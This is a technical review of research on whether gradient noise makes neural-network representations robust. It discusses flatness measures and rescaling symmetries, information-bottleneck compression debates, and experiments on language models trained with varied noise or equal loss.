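Braun and colleagues worked out what each kind of noise favours among all the best solutions of a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. Let H be the table of hidden activations for all training examples, let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices, and let |·|² be the sum of the squared entries. Apart from constants, the expected loss depends on

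- |W₂W₁|² under input noise
- |H|² + |W₂|² under weight noise, with suitably scaled noise in each layer

The product W₂W₁ is the function from input to output, and robustness to input noise depends only on this function. Input noise therefore favours some functions over others but does not constrain how the hidden layer represents the input. Two networks that compute the same function are equally robust to input noise, even if their hidden activations are very different.

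Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions most tolerant of weight noise have the same hidden activations, apart from rotations and reflections, so the training data alone determine how similar the representations of any two training inputs are. They call such representations task-specific. In one example, the inputs were vectors standing for 16 items, such as a pea, and the network had to output each item's place in a hierarchy of categories. In the most noise-tolerant solutions, items close in the hierarchy had similar representations, even though their input vectors were random.

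The paper's formula for weight noise can be extended to activation noise, which the paper does not analyse. Activation noise of fixed size adds an amount proportional to |W₂|², which can grow even when the sum |H|² + |W₂|² falls. Noise proportional to the overall size of the representation adds an amount proportional to |H|² · |W₂|². Multiplying all the hidden activations by a constant and dividing W₂ by the same constant leaves this product unchanged. The constant that minimises the sum makes it equal to 2 · |H| · |W₂|, so any solution with the smallest sum also has the smallest product. In these networks, the solutions that best tolerate weight noise therefore also best tolerate proportional activation noise.

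That guarantee covers only the most tolerant solutions. If |H|² is 16 and |W₂|² is 1/16, their sum is about 16 and their product is 1. If both are 4, the sum falls to 8 but the product rises to 16. A network that has become flatter without reaching the flattest solution may therefore be less robust to proportional activation noise than before.

Tolerance of weight noise also does not guarantee robustness to input noise. In images of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image. The weights from these pixels have no effect on the training loss, with or without weight noise, so they can be arbitrarily large. If they are large, noise in those pixels would disrupt the output.

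Braun and colleagues tested this in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained from eight random starting points on handwritten digits. They then edited the trained networks in ways that preserved the output on the training images. Changing the weights from unused input directions made the networks sensitive to input noise but not to weight noise. Rescaling hidden units, adding units with no outgoing weights, and duplicating units while halving their outgoing weights each made the networks sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise. Of these three edits, duplication did the least harm because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

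These networks did not reach their noise-tolerant solutions through gradient noise. The analysis covers every best solution, regardless of how a network reaches it, and the nonlinear test compares networks that the researchers edited by hand. Training with label noise and plain gradient steps should move a two-layer linear network toward the same solutions, because it lowers the trace of the Hessian. Adam lowers a different measure, so it may not necessarily lead to those solutions.

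### The rescaling objection

The two-weight example is a small case of a well-known objection. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, considered networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying the weights into such units by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of them by α leaves the network's function unchanged. But the curvature along the incoming weights is divided by α², and the curvature along the outgoing weights is multiplied by α². If the two layers originally contributed T₁ and T₂ to the trace of the Hessian, the new trace is

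T₁/α² + α²T₂

This can be arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues proved a similar result for the largest eigenvalue. They also showed that the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is not a useful measure of flatness either, because in these networks it is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers. A sharpness value on its own is therefore poor evidence about how a network generalises or how it responds to noisy inputs.

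Language models have another symmetry of this kind. Their last step, softmax, turns each token's score into a probability, and adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that a corresponding shift of the output weights can make one flatness-based measure grow without limit. It proposes using the measure's smallest value over all such shifts instead.

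The same fix works for rescaling. Rescaling can increase the trace above without limit but cannot reduce it below 2√(T₁T₂), which is the same for every α. For two-layer linear networks, this minimum is proportional to |H| · |W₂|, so a lower value means greater robustness to proportional activation noise. In the two-weight network, the minimum is 2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, which correctly indicates that the drift changed only the scale.

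Deeper networks have many more symmetries. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights, so that rescaling the layer doesn't change the result. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still called the general problem unsolved, because rescaling single neurons could change measures that other rescalings did not affect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews another approach, which measures the distance between two networks by how much their predictions differ rather than their weights.

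*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) argues that a useful measure must be invariant to rescaling, but that this invariance is not enough, since invariant measures differ widely in how well they predict generalisation.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting space. For networks that fit their data exactly under squared error, low sharpness in this sense limits the average sensitivity of the output to the input. Training with batch size B and learning rate η can be stable at a solution only if the solution's sharpness is at most 2B/η, so small batches and high learning rates rule out sharp solutions. In a test with a small network and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied this bound. But the limit on input sensitivity also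 depends on the size of the first layer's weights, so low sharpness implies little about this sensitivity when those weights are large.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, derive a similar bound for hidden activations, again for squared error and a training loss near zero. For a given layer, the output's average sensitivity to the incoming activations is at most

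(size of the layer's weights / typical size of its incoming activations) · √sharpness

In the two-weight network, the first factor for the hidden activation is b/a, which rises from 1/16 to 1 during the drift. This increase raises the bound from 0.25 to 1.41, even though the sharpness falls from 16 to 2.

Chen and colleagues found a closer link in practice between sharpness and sensitivity to the input. When they trained an 11-layer image classifier at three learning rates, higher rates led to lower sharpness and lower sensitivity. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, a sharpness measure adjusted for weight size was also positively correlated with normalised sensitivity. However, relative flatness showed no significant correlation with sensitivity in their tests, so the result depends on the measure used.

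### Input noise in transformers

Haris and colleagues measured robustness to input noise in transformers during training. For a function f of random numerical inputs, they define noise stability as

E[f(X) · f(Y)], where Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

Here X and Z are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and ρ sets how much of the original input remains. In sequences of tokens, each token stays with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and is otherwise replaced with a random one. With ρ = ½, a quarter of the tokens are replaced.

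In ordinary training on sparse parity, stability began high and fell. Learning the task requires this fall, because changing any relevant bit flips the correct answer. With ρ = ½, the correct function has a stability of 0.25 if two bits matter and 0.125 if three do. Stability began to fall before the validation loss dropped, so lower robustness to input noise was an early sign of generalisation.

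The researchers also trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, using a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples. It became less stable during ordinary training. When they added a term that rewarded stability, it stayed stable and reached 70% validation accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

Robustness to input noise can help a language model, but ordinary training did not produce it in these experiments. The model was tiny and was trained repeatedly on a small dataset, so large models trained in a single pass may behave differently. The experiments also did not measure tolerance of weight noise.

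### Training with noisy weights

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, studied weight noise because analog chips store weights as physical quantities, which have small errors. They trained an 18-layer network to sort photographs into 100 classes and tested it with random noise in its weights. The noise scaled with the largest weight in each group, so scaling up the weights would not make the noise relatively smaller.

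After ordinary training, the network classified 79.3% of new images correctly without noise but only 56.2% at a noise level of 0.05. When noise at a level of 0.06 was added to the weights throughout training, these accuracies were 78.0% and 71.0%. At every noise level tested, networks did best after training with somewhat stronger noise than the test used.

Their measurements during training are more relevant to the premise. In ordinary training, accuracy without noise rose until it levelled off, while accuracy with noisy weights peaked earlier and then declined. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation delayed the peak at moderate settings but did not prevent the decline. Only training with strong random noise in the weights prevented it, and accuracy with noisy weights then rose until it levelled off.

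The ordinary runs used random batches, so gradient noise was present, but it did not keep the network tolerant of proportional weight noise. This is evidence against the third premise in this setting. However, the learning rate fell during training and each image had a fixed label, both of which would have weakened the gradient noise. A language model trained at a constant learning rate would be a fairer test.

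Tolerance of weight noise also depends on the task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Networks that distinguished 0 from 7 tolerated much more weight noise than those that distinguished 7 from 9, which look more alike. A difference in tolerance between two networks is therefore hard to attribute to training unless both have learned the same task.

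### When the premise holds

Premise 4 is most plausible where the network cannot become more tolerant of weight noise by shrinking its activations. Many transformers partly meet this condition because they normalise the activations entering each block, which gives every vector the same length apart from learned scale factors. If |h| is fixed, noise in the next weight matrix acts like noise of fixed size in that matrix's output. When the loss becomes less sensitive to this noise, the later layers must have become more robust to it.

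Normalisation does not cover every matrix. Inside an attention block, one matrix produces the vectors that tokens pass to each other, and another transforms the result. Doubling the first and halving the second alters the sharpness but leaves the output unchanged, so a fall in the sharpness of the whole model could still reflect a change of scale. Supporting the premise would require either a fall that remains after researchers remove the effect of such rescalings, or confirmation from direct tests with activation noise.

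The original transformer also normalises the vectors that its encoder passes to the decoder. If Conklin and Smith followed that design, weight noise could have favoured encoder representations that the decoder reads more reliably. But their models eventually answered out-of-distribution questions that combined familiar words in new ways, which is different from answering old questions despite noisy activations. Even if the encoder's representations became more robust to activation noise, that alone would not show that this helped the models with unfamiliar inputs.

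## Whether gradient noise causes representations to compress

Conklin and Smith treat compression as a sign that noise has made their models' representations robust. The idea that noisy updates compress representations comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, whose 2017 paper started a long dispute. The most direct evidence against it is that some networks compress about as much when they train without gradient noise. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) still cites the 2017 paper for the claim that gradient noise reduces the information hidden layers keep about the input. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), however, points out that full-batch training can produce similar compression.

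### The information bottleneck and the information plane

Tishby and two colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to decide what a summary should keep. Let X be an input, Y the label to predict from it, and T a representation of the input. The method looks for the T that minimises

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β is a positive number that sets how much a bit of information about the label is worth. Suppose that X is a series of 12 fair coin flips and Y is the result of the first. A full copy of X scores 12 − β, the first flip alone scores 1 − β, and an empty representation scores 0. If β is greater than 1, the best representation keeps the first flip and drops the rest.

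The information plane is a graph with I(X; T) on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is a point that moves during training. The point rises when the layer gains information about the label and moves left when the layer loses information about the input. This loss is called compression. A later layer cannot have more information about the input or the label than an earlier one, since everything it receives comes through the earlier layer. The bottleneck formula gives a curve showing the most label information possible for each amount of input information.

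### The case for compression by diffusion

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 12-bit inputs, with each bit standing for a point on a sphere, giving 4,096 possible patterns. The label depended on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Grouping patterns that are rotations of one another gives 64 groups, so a layer could go from 12 bits of input information to 6 or fewer without losing any information about the label. The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To measure information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins.

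They trained 50 networks from different random weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns, with no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. At first, in what the paper calls the drift phase, the average gradient was much larger than the variation between batches. At about epoch 350 a diffusion phase began, in which the average was much smaller than the variation.

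The two changes came at about the same time, and the paper explains the compression as a result of the diffusion:

1. Once the average gradient is small, random pushes spread the weights among the settings that keep the training error low.
2. The weights eventually follow the distribution with the highest entropy that the training error allows.
3. Such weights also maximise H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when a layer's activations are known.
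4. I(X; T) equals H(X) − H(X|T), and H(X) is fixed, so the layer keeps as little information about the input as it can.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label as they compressed, and they attributed most of the overfitting to the compression.

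### Entropy over runs and entropy over inputs

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), a revised version of a 2018 conference paper, disputes both the theory and the measurements. Its theoretical objection is that random weights do not imply uncertainty about the input. The entropy of the weights describes how much they vary between training runs, while H(X|T) describes how much a single trained network, with fixed weights, leaves unknown about its input. The entropy of the weights can therefore be high when H(X|T) is zero.

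For example, suppose the input is 1 or −1, and a hidden unit ends up copying it in half of all training runs and reversing its sign in the other half. Someone who sees the activation without knowing which run it came from learns nothing about the input. Within any one run, however, the activation identifies the input exactly, so the random outcome of training has not compressed the representation.

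### How saturation can look like compression

Saxe and colleagues also explain how the compression could have appeared without diffusion. They consider a single hidden unit that multiplies a Gaussian input x by a weight w and applies tanh. The input fully determines the binned activation, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the binned activation. The table gives this entropy for 30 bins between −1 and 1. The last column is for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), with as many bins of the same width as needed.

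| Weight w | Tanh unit (bits) | ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh activations fall in the few bins around zero. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. Larger weights saturate the tanh, pushing most activations toward −1 or 1, where the function is nearly flat. At w = 100, about 99% of the activations lie in the two outermost bins, so the measurement captures little more than the sign of the input. The ReLU sends half of the inputs to zero at any weight, but the activations for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

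Networks usually start with small weights. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network has to increase its weights to learn anything nonlinear. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves report that the weights grew considerably during training. The measured information should therefore rise and then fall, even if the weights grow smoothly and without noise.

Experiments by Saxe and colleagues support this. They reproduced the original compression with tanh, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. The same difference appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating information. A function that saturates more slowly than tanh produced less compression, and a smooth version of ReLU produced none.

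Compression also depended on the choice of bins. When the team narrowed the bins near −1 and 1 so that they were evenly spaced in the unit's input rather than its output, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. Measured at the computer's full precision, most layers kept all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training.

Changes of scale can cause a similar illusion. To get a finite value without bins, researchers often calculate the information that would remain if the activations contained noise of a fixed size. In the two-weight network from the earlier discussion of label noise, with a standard Gaussian input and an assumed activation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hidden activation carries 5.3 bits about the input at (4, 0.25) and 3.3 bits at (1, 1). Drift from the first setting to the second would therefore count as 2 bits of compression,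 but it also makes the output more sensitive to activation noise of this size. If the network starts at (0.25, 4) instead, the drift raises the information from 1.4 to 3.3 bits and makes the output less sensitive. In this network, compression accompanies a loss of robustness to activation noise, contrary to Conklin and Smith's fifth premise.

### Compression without gradient noise

To test whether noise was necessary, Saxe and colleagues trained the same kinds of network with gradients computed from a single randomly chosen example and with gradients computed from the full batch, which have no noise and so cause no diffusion. The tanh networks compressed to a similar extent with both methods, and the ReLU networks did not compress with either. Gradient noise was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compression in these networks.

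The switch from drift to diffusion did not reliably indicate compression either, since it also occurred in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues found it in a linear network with one hidden unit, where the measured information could only rise, because the first weight kept growing.

They attribute the switch to the normal course of training. When the weights are small, increasing them reduces the loss on nearly every example, so the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Near the minimum, the gradients still differ between examples but cancel on average, as in the coin example. These differences exist in full-batch training too, although the updates use only the average. A low ratio of average gradient to variation therefore shows that the gradients differ between examples, but it doesn't show that these differences are changing the representation.

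The full-batch experiment shows that noise was not needed for compression in small tanh networks, where saturation could also cause it. It leaves open whether noise compresses representations in networks that do not saturate. The inputs in the original task also determined the labels almost completely, with a mutual information of 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, so gradient noise should have become weak as the networks fitted their data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did observe that it eventually decreased. Gradient noise does not fade in this way at a language model's loss floor.

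### Compression and generalisation

Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks and assumed a fixed level of activation noise, which let them calculate the information exactly. Some of these networks generalised well and others overfitted badly, but none compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the original patterns compressed but still overfitted.

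Discarding irrelevant information may help a network generalise, but it need not reduce the network's total information about the input. In another experiment, a linear network received 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no overall compression. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. Measuring total information can therefore miss compression that helps a network generalise, and it can also detect compression that does not help.

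### What binned measurements capture

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) clarified what the earlier studies had measured. In a tanh network without internal noise, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true mutual information between the input and each layer therefore stays at 12 bits before, during and after training, so any change in the binned value must come from the binning.

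The team added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training and testing so that the quantity they studied could change. Small amounts hardly affected performance. On handwritten digits, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made about 50 validation errors, the same as networks without noise.

In one example, a single tanh unit learned to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. At first all four activations were the same. They moved apart until they could be distinguished despite the noise, and the unit then carried about 2 bits of information about its input. As training continued, tanh squeezed the activations for the three inputs with the same label into a cluster. This reduced the information to about 1.5 bits when two of them had merged and about 0.8 bits when all three had.

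The same thing happened in a noisy version of the original tanh network. Its information about the input fell as the activations gathered in the corners of the space of possible values. The binned entropy changed similarly, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that it measures clustering, although it is not a valid estimate of mutual information. They also found compression in a linear network and in a constructed example with a unit that never fully saturates, so saturation is only one possible cause.

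To test whether the network needed this clustering, they added a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most units from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network without the penalty, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing. The difference in accuracy is small, and the penalty may have helped in other ways, but these results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks generalise because they compress.

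Clustering is plausibly connected to robustness. When a tanh unit's total input is 3, an error of 0.1 in that input changes the activation by only about 0.001, compared with about 0.1 when the input is 0. But the large weights that saturate a unit also make it more sensitive near the boundary between clusters. If the unit computes tanh(wx) and x = 0, an error of 0.1 in x changes the activation by 0.76 when w = 10, compared with 0.1 when w = 1. Saturation therefore makes a representation more robust for most inputs and less robust for the few near the boundary. Ordinary gradient descent can cause saturation by enlarging the weights, so even compression that reflects real robustness is not evidence of gradient noise.

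### Exact measurements in networks with few values

The disagreement about bins led researchers to study networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) rounded every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) during both training and measurement. Any information that a layer loses is therefore unavailable to later layers, and they can calculate the loss exactly. They repeated the original task 50 times for each type of network.

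With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, but the earlier hidden layers kept nearly all their information. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original compression was not just an artifact of binning, and that Saxe and colleagues were right about ReLU networks on this task. They found a little compression in a different ReLU network, which passed images of digits through a layer of just two units. Wider networks were more accurate, but their layers lost so little information that the measurements were uninformative.

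These results help explain why the literature is divided. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies, of which six observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. The estimation method still matters. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that switching from binning to another common estimator, which showed no clear phases, changed the interpretation of image classifiers.

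In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, a larger study, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used the simplest case, in which every measured unit is either on or off. They trained 375 such networks on the original task and three sets of images. They measured only narrow layers because an estimate from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits. With 1,000 samples, for example, the estimate levels off at about 10 bits, even if a layer of 20 independent units carries 20 bits.

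Most of these networks ended with at least 25% less information about the input than they had at their peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the activations largely collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. Most of that change happened in the first 100 of 3,000 epochs. Stronger weight decay increased compression on two of the four datasets, which points to a cause other than gradient noise. The link between compression and accuracy varied with the task, the architecture and the amount of weight decay. Neither Nothnagel and Geiger nor Lorenzen and colleagues compared random batches with full-batch training, so their results do not show whether noise contributed.

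### Shwartz-Ziv's defence

Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), defends the original theory with new evidence and mathematics. It objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for every layer and epoch of a ReLU network, although the size of the activations changes greatly. It also cites studies that found compression in ReLU networks with bins or noise levels adjusted to the activations. The objection is fair, but the quantised networks reset their range for each layer at every epoch, and their ReLU layers still did not compress on the original task. The objection also does not apply to the full-batch result for tanh, whose activations always lie between −1 and 1.

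The thesis adds an experiment that varies batch size. When the switch from drift to diffusion came later, compression also began later, and the relation was roughly linear. This is the closest the original theory comes to a test that varies gradient noise. But batch size also affects how quickly a network fits its data. If the switch and compression both start once the network has fitted its data, their timing will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

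Shwartz-Ziv also offers a proof that diffusion compresses representations. It splits the weights between two layers into their values at the start of the diffusion phase and the random changes that accumulate afterwards. The original weights carry the signal, and the proof treats the contribution of the changes as noise. As the changes grow, the noise increases relative to the signal, so the next layer should retain less information.

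However, the accumulated changes are fixed in any one trained network, so their contribution also carries information about the layer's activations. Suppose that a layer has two independent activations, a and b, each with variance 1. The next layer receives a before diffusion and a + 3b after it, each with measurement noise of variance 0.01. Its information about a falls from 3.3 bits to less than 0.1, but its information about the two activations together rises from 3.3 to 5.0 bits. The bound applies only to the next layer's information about the original signal, not to its information about the whole previous layer. Treating the accumulated changes as noise again confuses randomness across runs with uncertainty about inputs.

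To connect compression with generalisation, the thesis presents a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss. For large inputs that meet certain statistical conditions, with probability 1 − δ,

gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2m

where m is the number of training examples. With 3,500 examples and a probability of 95%, the gap is at most about 0.38 if the representation carries 10 bits and 0.07 if it carries 5. But the true information in a tanh network without internal noise stays at 12 bits on the original task, which would leave the bound at 0.77 throughout training. Shwartz-Ziv also acknowledges that networks learn their representations from the same examples that the bound counts, which can lead to considerable overfitting. The thesis argues that diffusion prevents this, so the bound cannot serve as independent evidence that diffusion helps.

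Some research the thesis reviews does link compression with generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues found that networks whose last layer compressed more tended to be more accurate, and that penalising large weights strongly increased compression. Elad and colleagues saw no compression in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits in the usual way, but did see it when they added weight decay. These results suggest that weight decay, and not only noise, could explain a correlation between compression and accuracy.

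### Clustering in other kinds of network

Clustering also occurs outside tanh networks and the original task. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the variation among representations within each class sets an upper limit on how much information they keep beyond what the label requires. If representations of the same class move closer together late in training, this limit falls. The result explains late compression in a classifier as the effect of this clustering, whether or not gradient noise causes it.

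The entropy that Conklin and Smith measured in their transformers is also binned, so it too reflects clustering. Saturation probably does not explain its decline, at least if their encoders ended with a normalisation step, as in the original transformer, rather than with tanh. They measured each dimension separately, which may reveal changes that the entropy of a whole layer does not show. In a larger image classifier that Goldfeld and colleagues examined, the binned entropy of whole layers stayed close to its maximum even with only two bins per unit, while the entropy of most single units in one layer gradually fell.

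Conklin and colleagues have since extended the information plane to language models and acknowledge the dispute over how general the compression phase is. Studies of small networks separated compression from gradient noise by using full-batch training. This is impractical for language models, so researchers have to compare weaker and stronger noise instead.

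## Experiments that vary noise or hold the loss equal in language models

To test whether gradient noise makes a language model more robust, researchers would have to vary the noise, train the models to the same loss, and then disturb their weights or activations. Two teams have each done part of this. The first compared models with equal loss but did not vary the noise. It argues that noise leads to more useful representations even when every example is new. The second varied the noise but measured only the loss and the outputs, and it argues that noise has no lasting effect when every example is new.

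### Equal loss but different representations

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated one dataset from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step), and one from OPT, an existing language model, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The models learned to fill in masked tokens and could not overfit because the supply of text was unlimited.

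The team then tested how useful the models' hidden activations were for a new task, such as identifying a hidden state or a grammatical category in the sentence's parse tree. They usually trained only a linear classifier on the activations, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the representations.

In the first of three comparisons, training continued after the loss had levelled off. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points for a model trained on the grammar and by 4.0 points for one trained on the hidden Markov model, while the trace of the Hessian fell.

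The second experiment compared models of different sizes with almost the same loss. Larger models were up to 6.9 points more accurate on the grammar, up to 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and up to 2.0 on the OPT text. In another test on the grammar, as model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

In the third, they trained a model with an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful without raising its loss. They also tested a "lookup table", whose representation of a sentence consists of the true token probabilities and nothing else:

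| Representation | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True token probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model trained with the harmful objective.

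These results show that the loss does not determine how useful a representation is. They are also evidence that compression is not a benefit in itself, since the lookup table discards everything that does not affect the predictions, yet had the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy may be low because probabilities are hard to use in a linear classifier, but more compression clearly did not help here.

However, none of the three comparisons varied gradient noise. The comparison using the harmful objective shows that worse representations can have nearly equal loss, but not that noise steers training away from them. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides sharpness. The first comparison is the most relevant, but it used AdamW, which normally includes weight decay, and the loss had not quite reached its minimum, so a small gradient remained.

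### What the theorem on flatness covers

Liu and colleagues also extended the label-noise theory to language models, where the uncertainty of the masked tokens already acts as label noise. They prove that if training starts from a point with the lowest loss, plain gradient steps on fresh text make the weights drift along the set of points with equal loss toward a lower Hessian trace.

The theorem does not explain the team's own measurements, because AdamW does not take plain gradient steps. The later theory of drift under Adam predicts a fall in a different measure of sharpness, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Each model trained for more than 30,000 steps, which may or may not have been long enough for this drift. A faster process, such as weight decay, could also have lowered the trace.

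A second theorem links flatness to representations that work on unfamiliar inputs. The training data are strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in one missing bracket. If the rest of the string is "(()()", the missing bracket must be a right one. A model can solve this with two hidden units, one active when there are more left brackets and the other when there are more right brackets. It can also use many units with random weights, whose contributions largely cancel.

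The flattest solutions avoid such cancellation. The new task is to count how many more of one bracket than the other appear in random strings, most of which are unbalanced. Once a new output layer is fitted to n examples, the flattest solution counts correctly on all strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten examples.

In this case, tolerance of weight noise provably leads to a representation that generalises beyond the training distribution. Gradient noise would not lead to that representation, because the visible brackets always determine the hidden one, so the noise vanishes once the model fits the strings.

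### Later tests at larger scale

Later experiments on real text confirm that models with similar losses can differ in their performance on other tasks, but they point to causes other than noise. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares OLMo-2 models with 1 billion weights that differ only in weight decay. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pre-training loss slightly worse (2.621 instead of 2.609), but the model with stronger decay did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset).

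Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed the optimiser to favour weights where the gradients from different data sources agree. Their method takes short steps on several sources in turn and uses the total displacement as its gradient. A model with 3 billion weights reached nearly the same training loss as with the usual method, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was up to 15 percentage points higher. The researchers attribute the gain to bringing the best weights for each source closer together, and they deliberately leave flatness out of their analysis.

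O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested flatness more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four commercial datasets and estimated sharpness with the Fisher trace, a measure based on gradient size. Among runs with matched loss, flatness did not reliably help to predict output quality. Replacing AdamW with the Muon optimiser led to flatter solutions on all four datasets but about the same task quality, although the Muon models retained more of their general ability to follow instructions. These results suggest that the link between flatness and usefulness does not hold everywhere, but they do not refute the findings on artificial text, because fine-tuning is short and starts from a trained model.

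### Cutting the noise in single-pass training

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, varied the noise by training GPT-2 small on web text with different batch sizes. They kept the learning rate at 0.0006 and used Adam without weight decay. Some runs used new data in every batch, while others trained repeatedly on about 100 million tokens.

When the data were repeated, large batches lowered the loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss on unseen text. With fresh data, larger batches were better after any given number of steps, partly because a batch eight times as large contains eight times as many tokens. In image models, small batches were better after the same number of examples.

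The team proposed the "golden path" hypothesis to explain the results on fresh data. It holds that noisy training follows roughly the same path as noiseless training but lags behind and fluctuates around it. The alternative is a "fork in the road", where noise leads the model to learn a different function.

To tell these apart, they trained one model with batches of 64 sequences (about 131,000 tokens) and another with batches of 512 (about 1 million tokens), which make the gradient less noisy. After 2,880 steps, they switched the first model to the larger batches. Its loss fell sharply and then followed almost the same curve as the low-noise model's, only later. Switching at other times gave similar results. When they switched a low-noise model to small batches, its loss jumped and then followed the high-noise curve.

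Two models can have the same loss but make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the predictions. For each token position, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, this distance is 0.1. Soon after the switch, the distance between the formerly noisy model and a low-noise model with the same loss was no larger than the distance between two low-noise models with different random seeds.

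This is good evidence that gradient noise has little lasting effect on what a language model predicts, at least in short runs. It cannot rule out effects smaller than the difference between random seeds.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for quadratic losses, showing that the weights, averaged over the noise, follow the noiseless path exactly. But a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so there is no flatter region for the weights to drift toward. The proof therefore leaves out the mechanism that the label-noise theory describes.

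### Where the two studies conflict

The experiments themselves do not contradict each other:

| | Liu and colleagues | Vyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh artificial text | Fresh and repeated web text |
| Training loss | Close to its minimum | Still falling on fresh text |
| What varied | Training time, model size, objective | Batch size |
| What they measured | Usefulness of activations, sharpness | Loss, output probabilities |

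Comparing models' outputs can miss differences in their hidden activations. All models with the lowest possible loss on the artificial text make the same predictions, so the distance between their outputs is zero, but their representations still differ in usefulness. Vyas and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results cannot support their conclusion that noise does not significantly affect learned representations.

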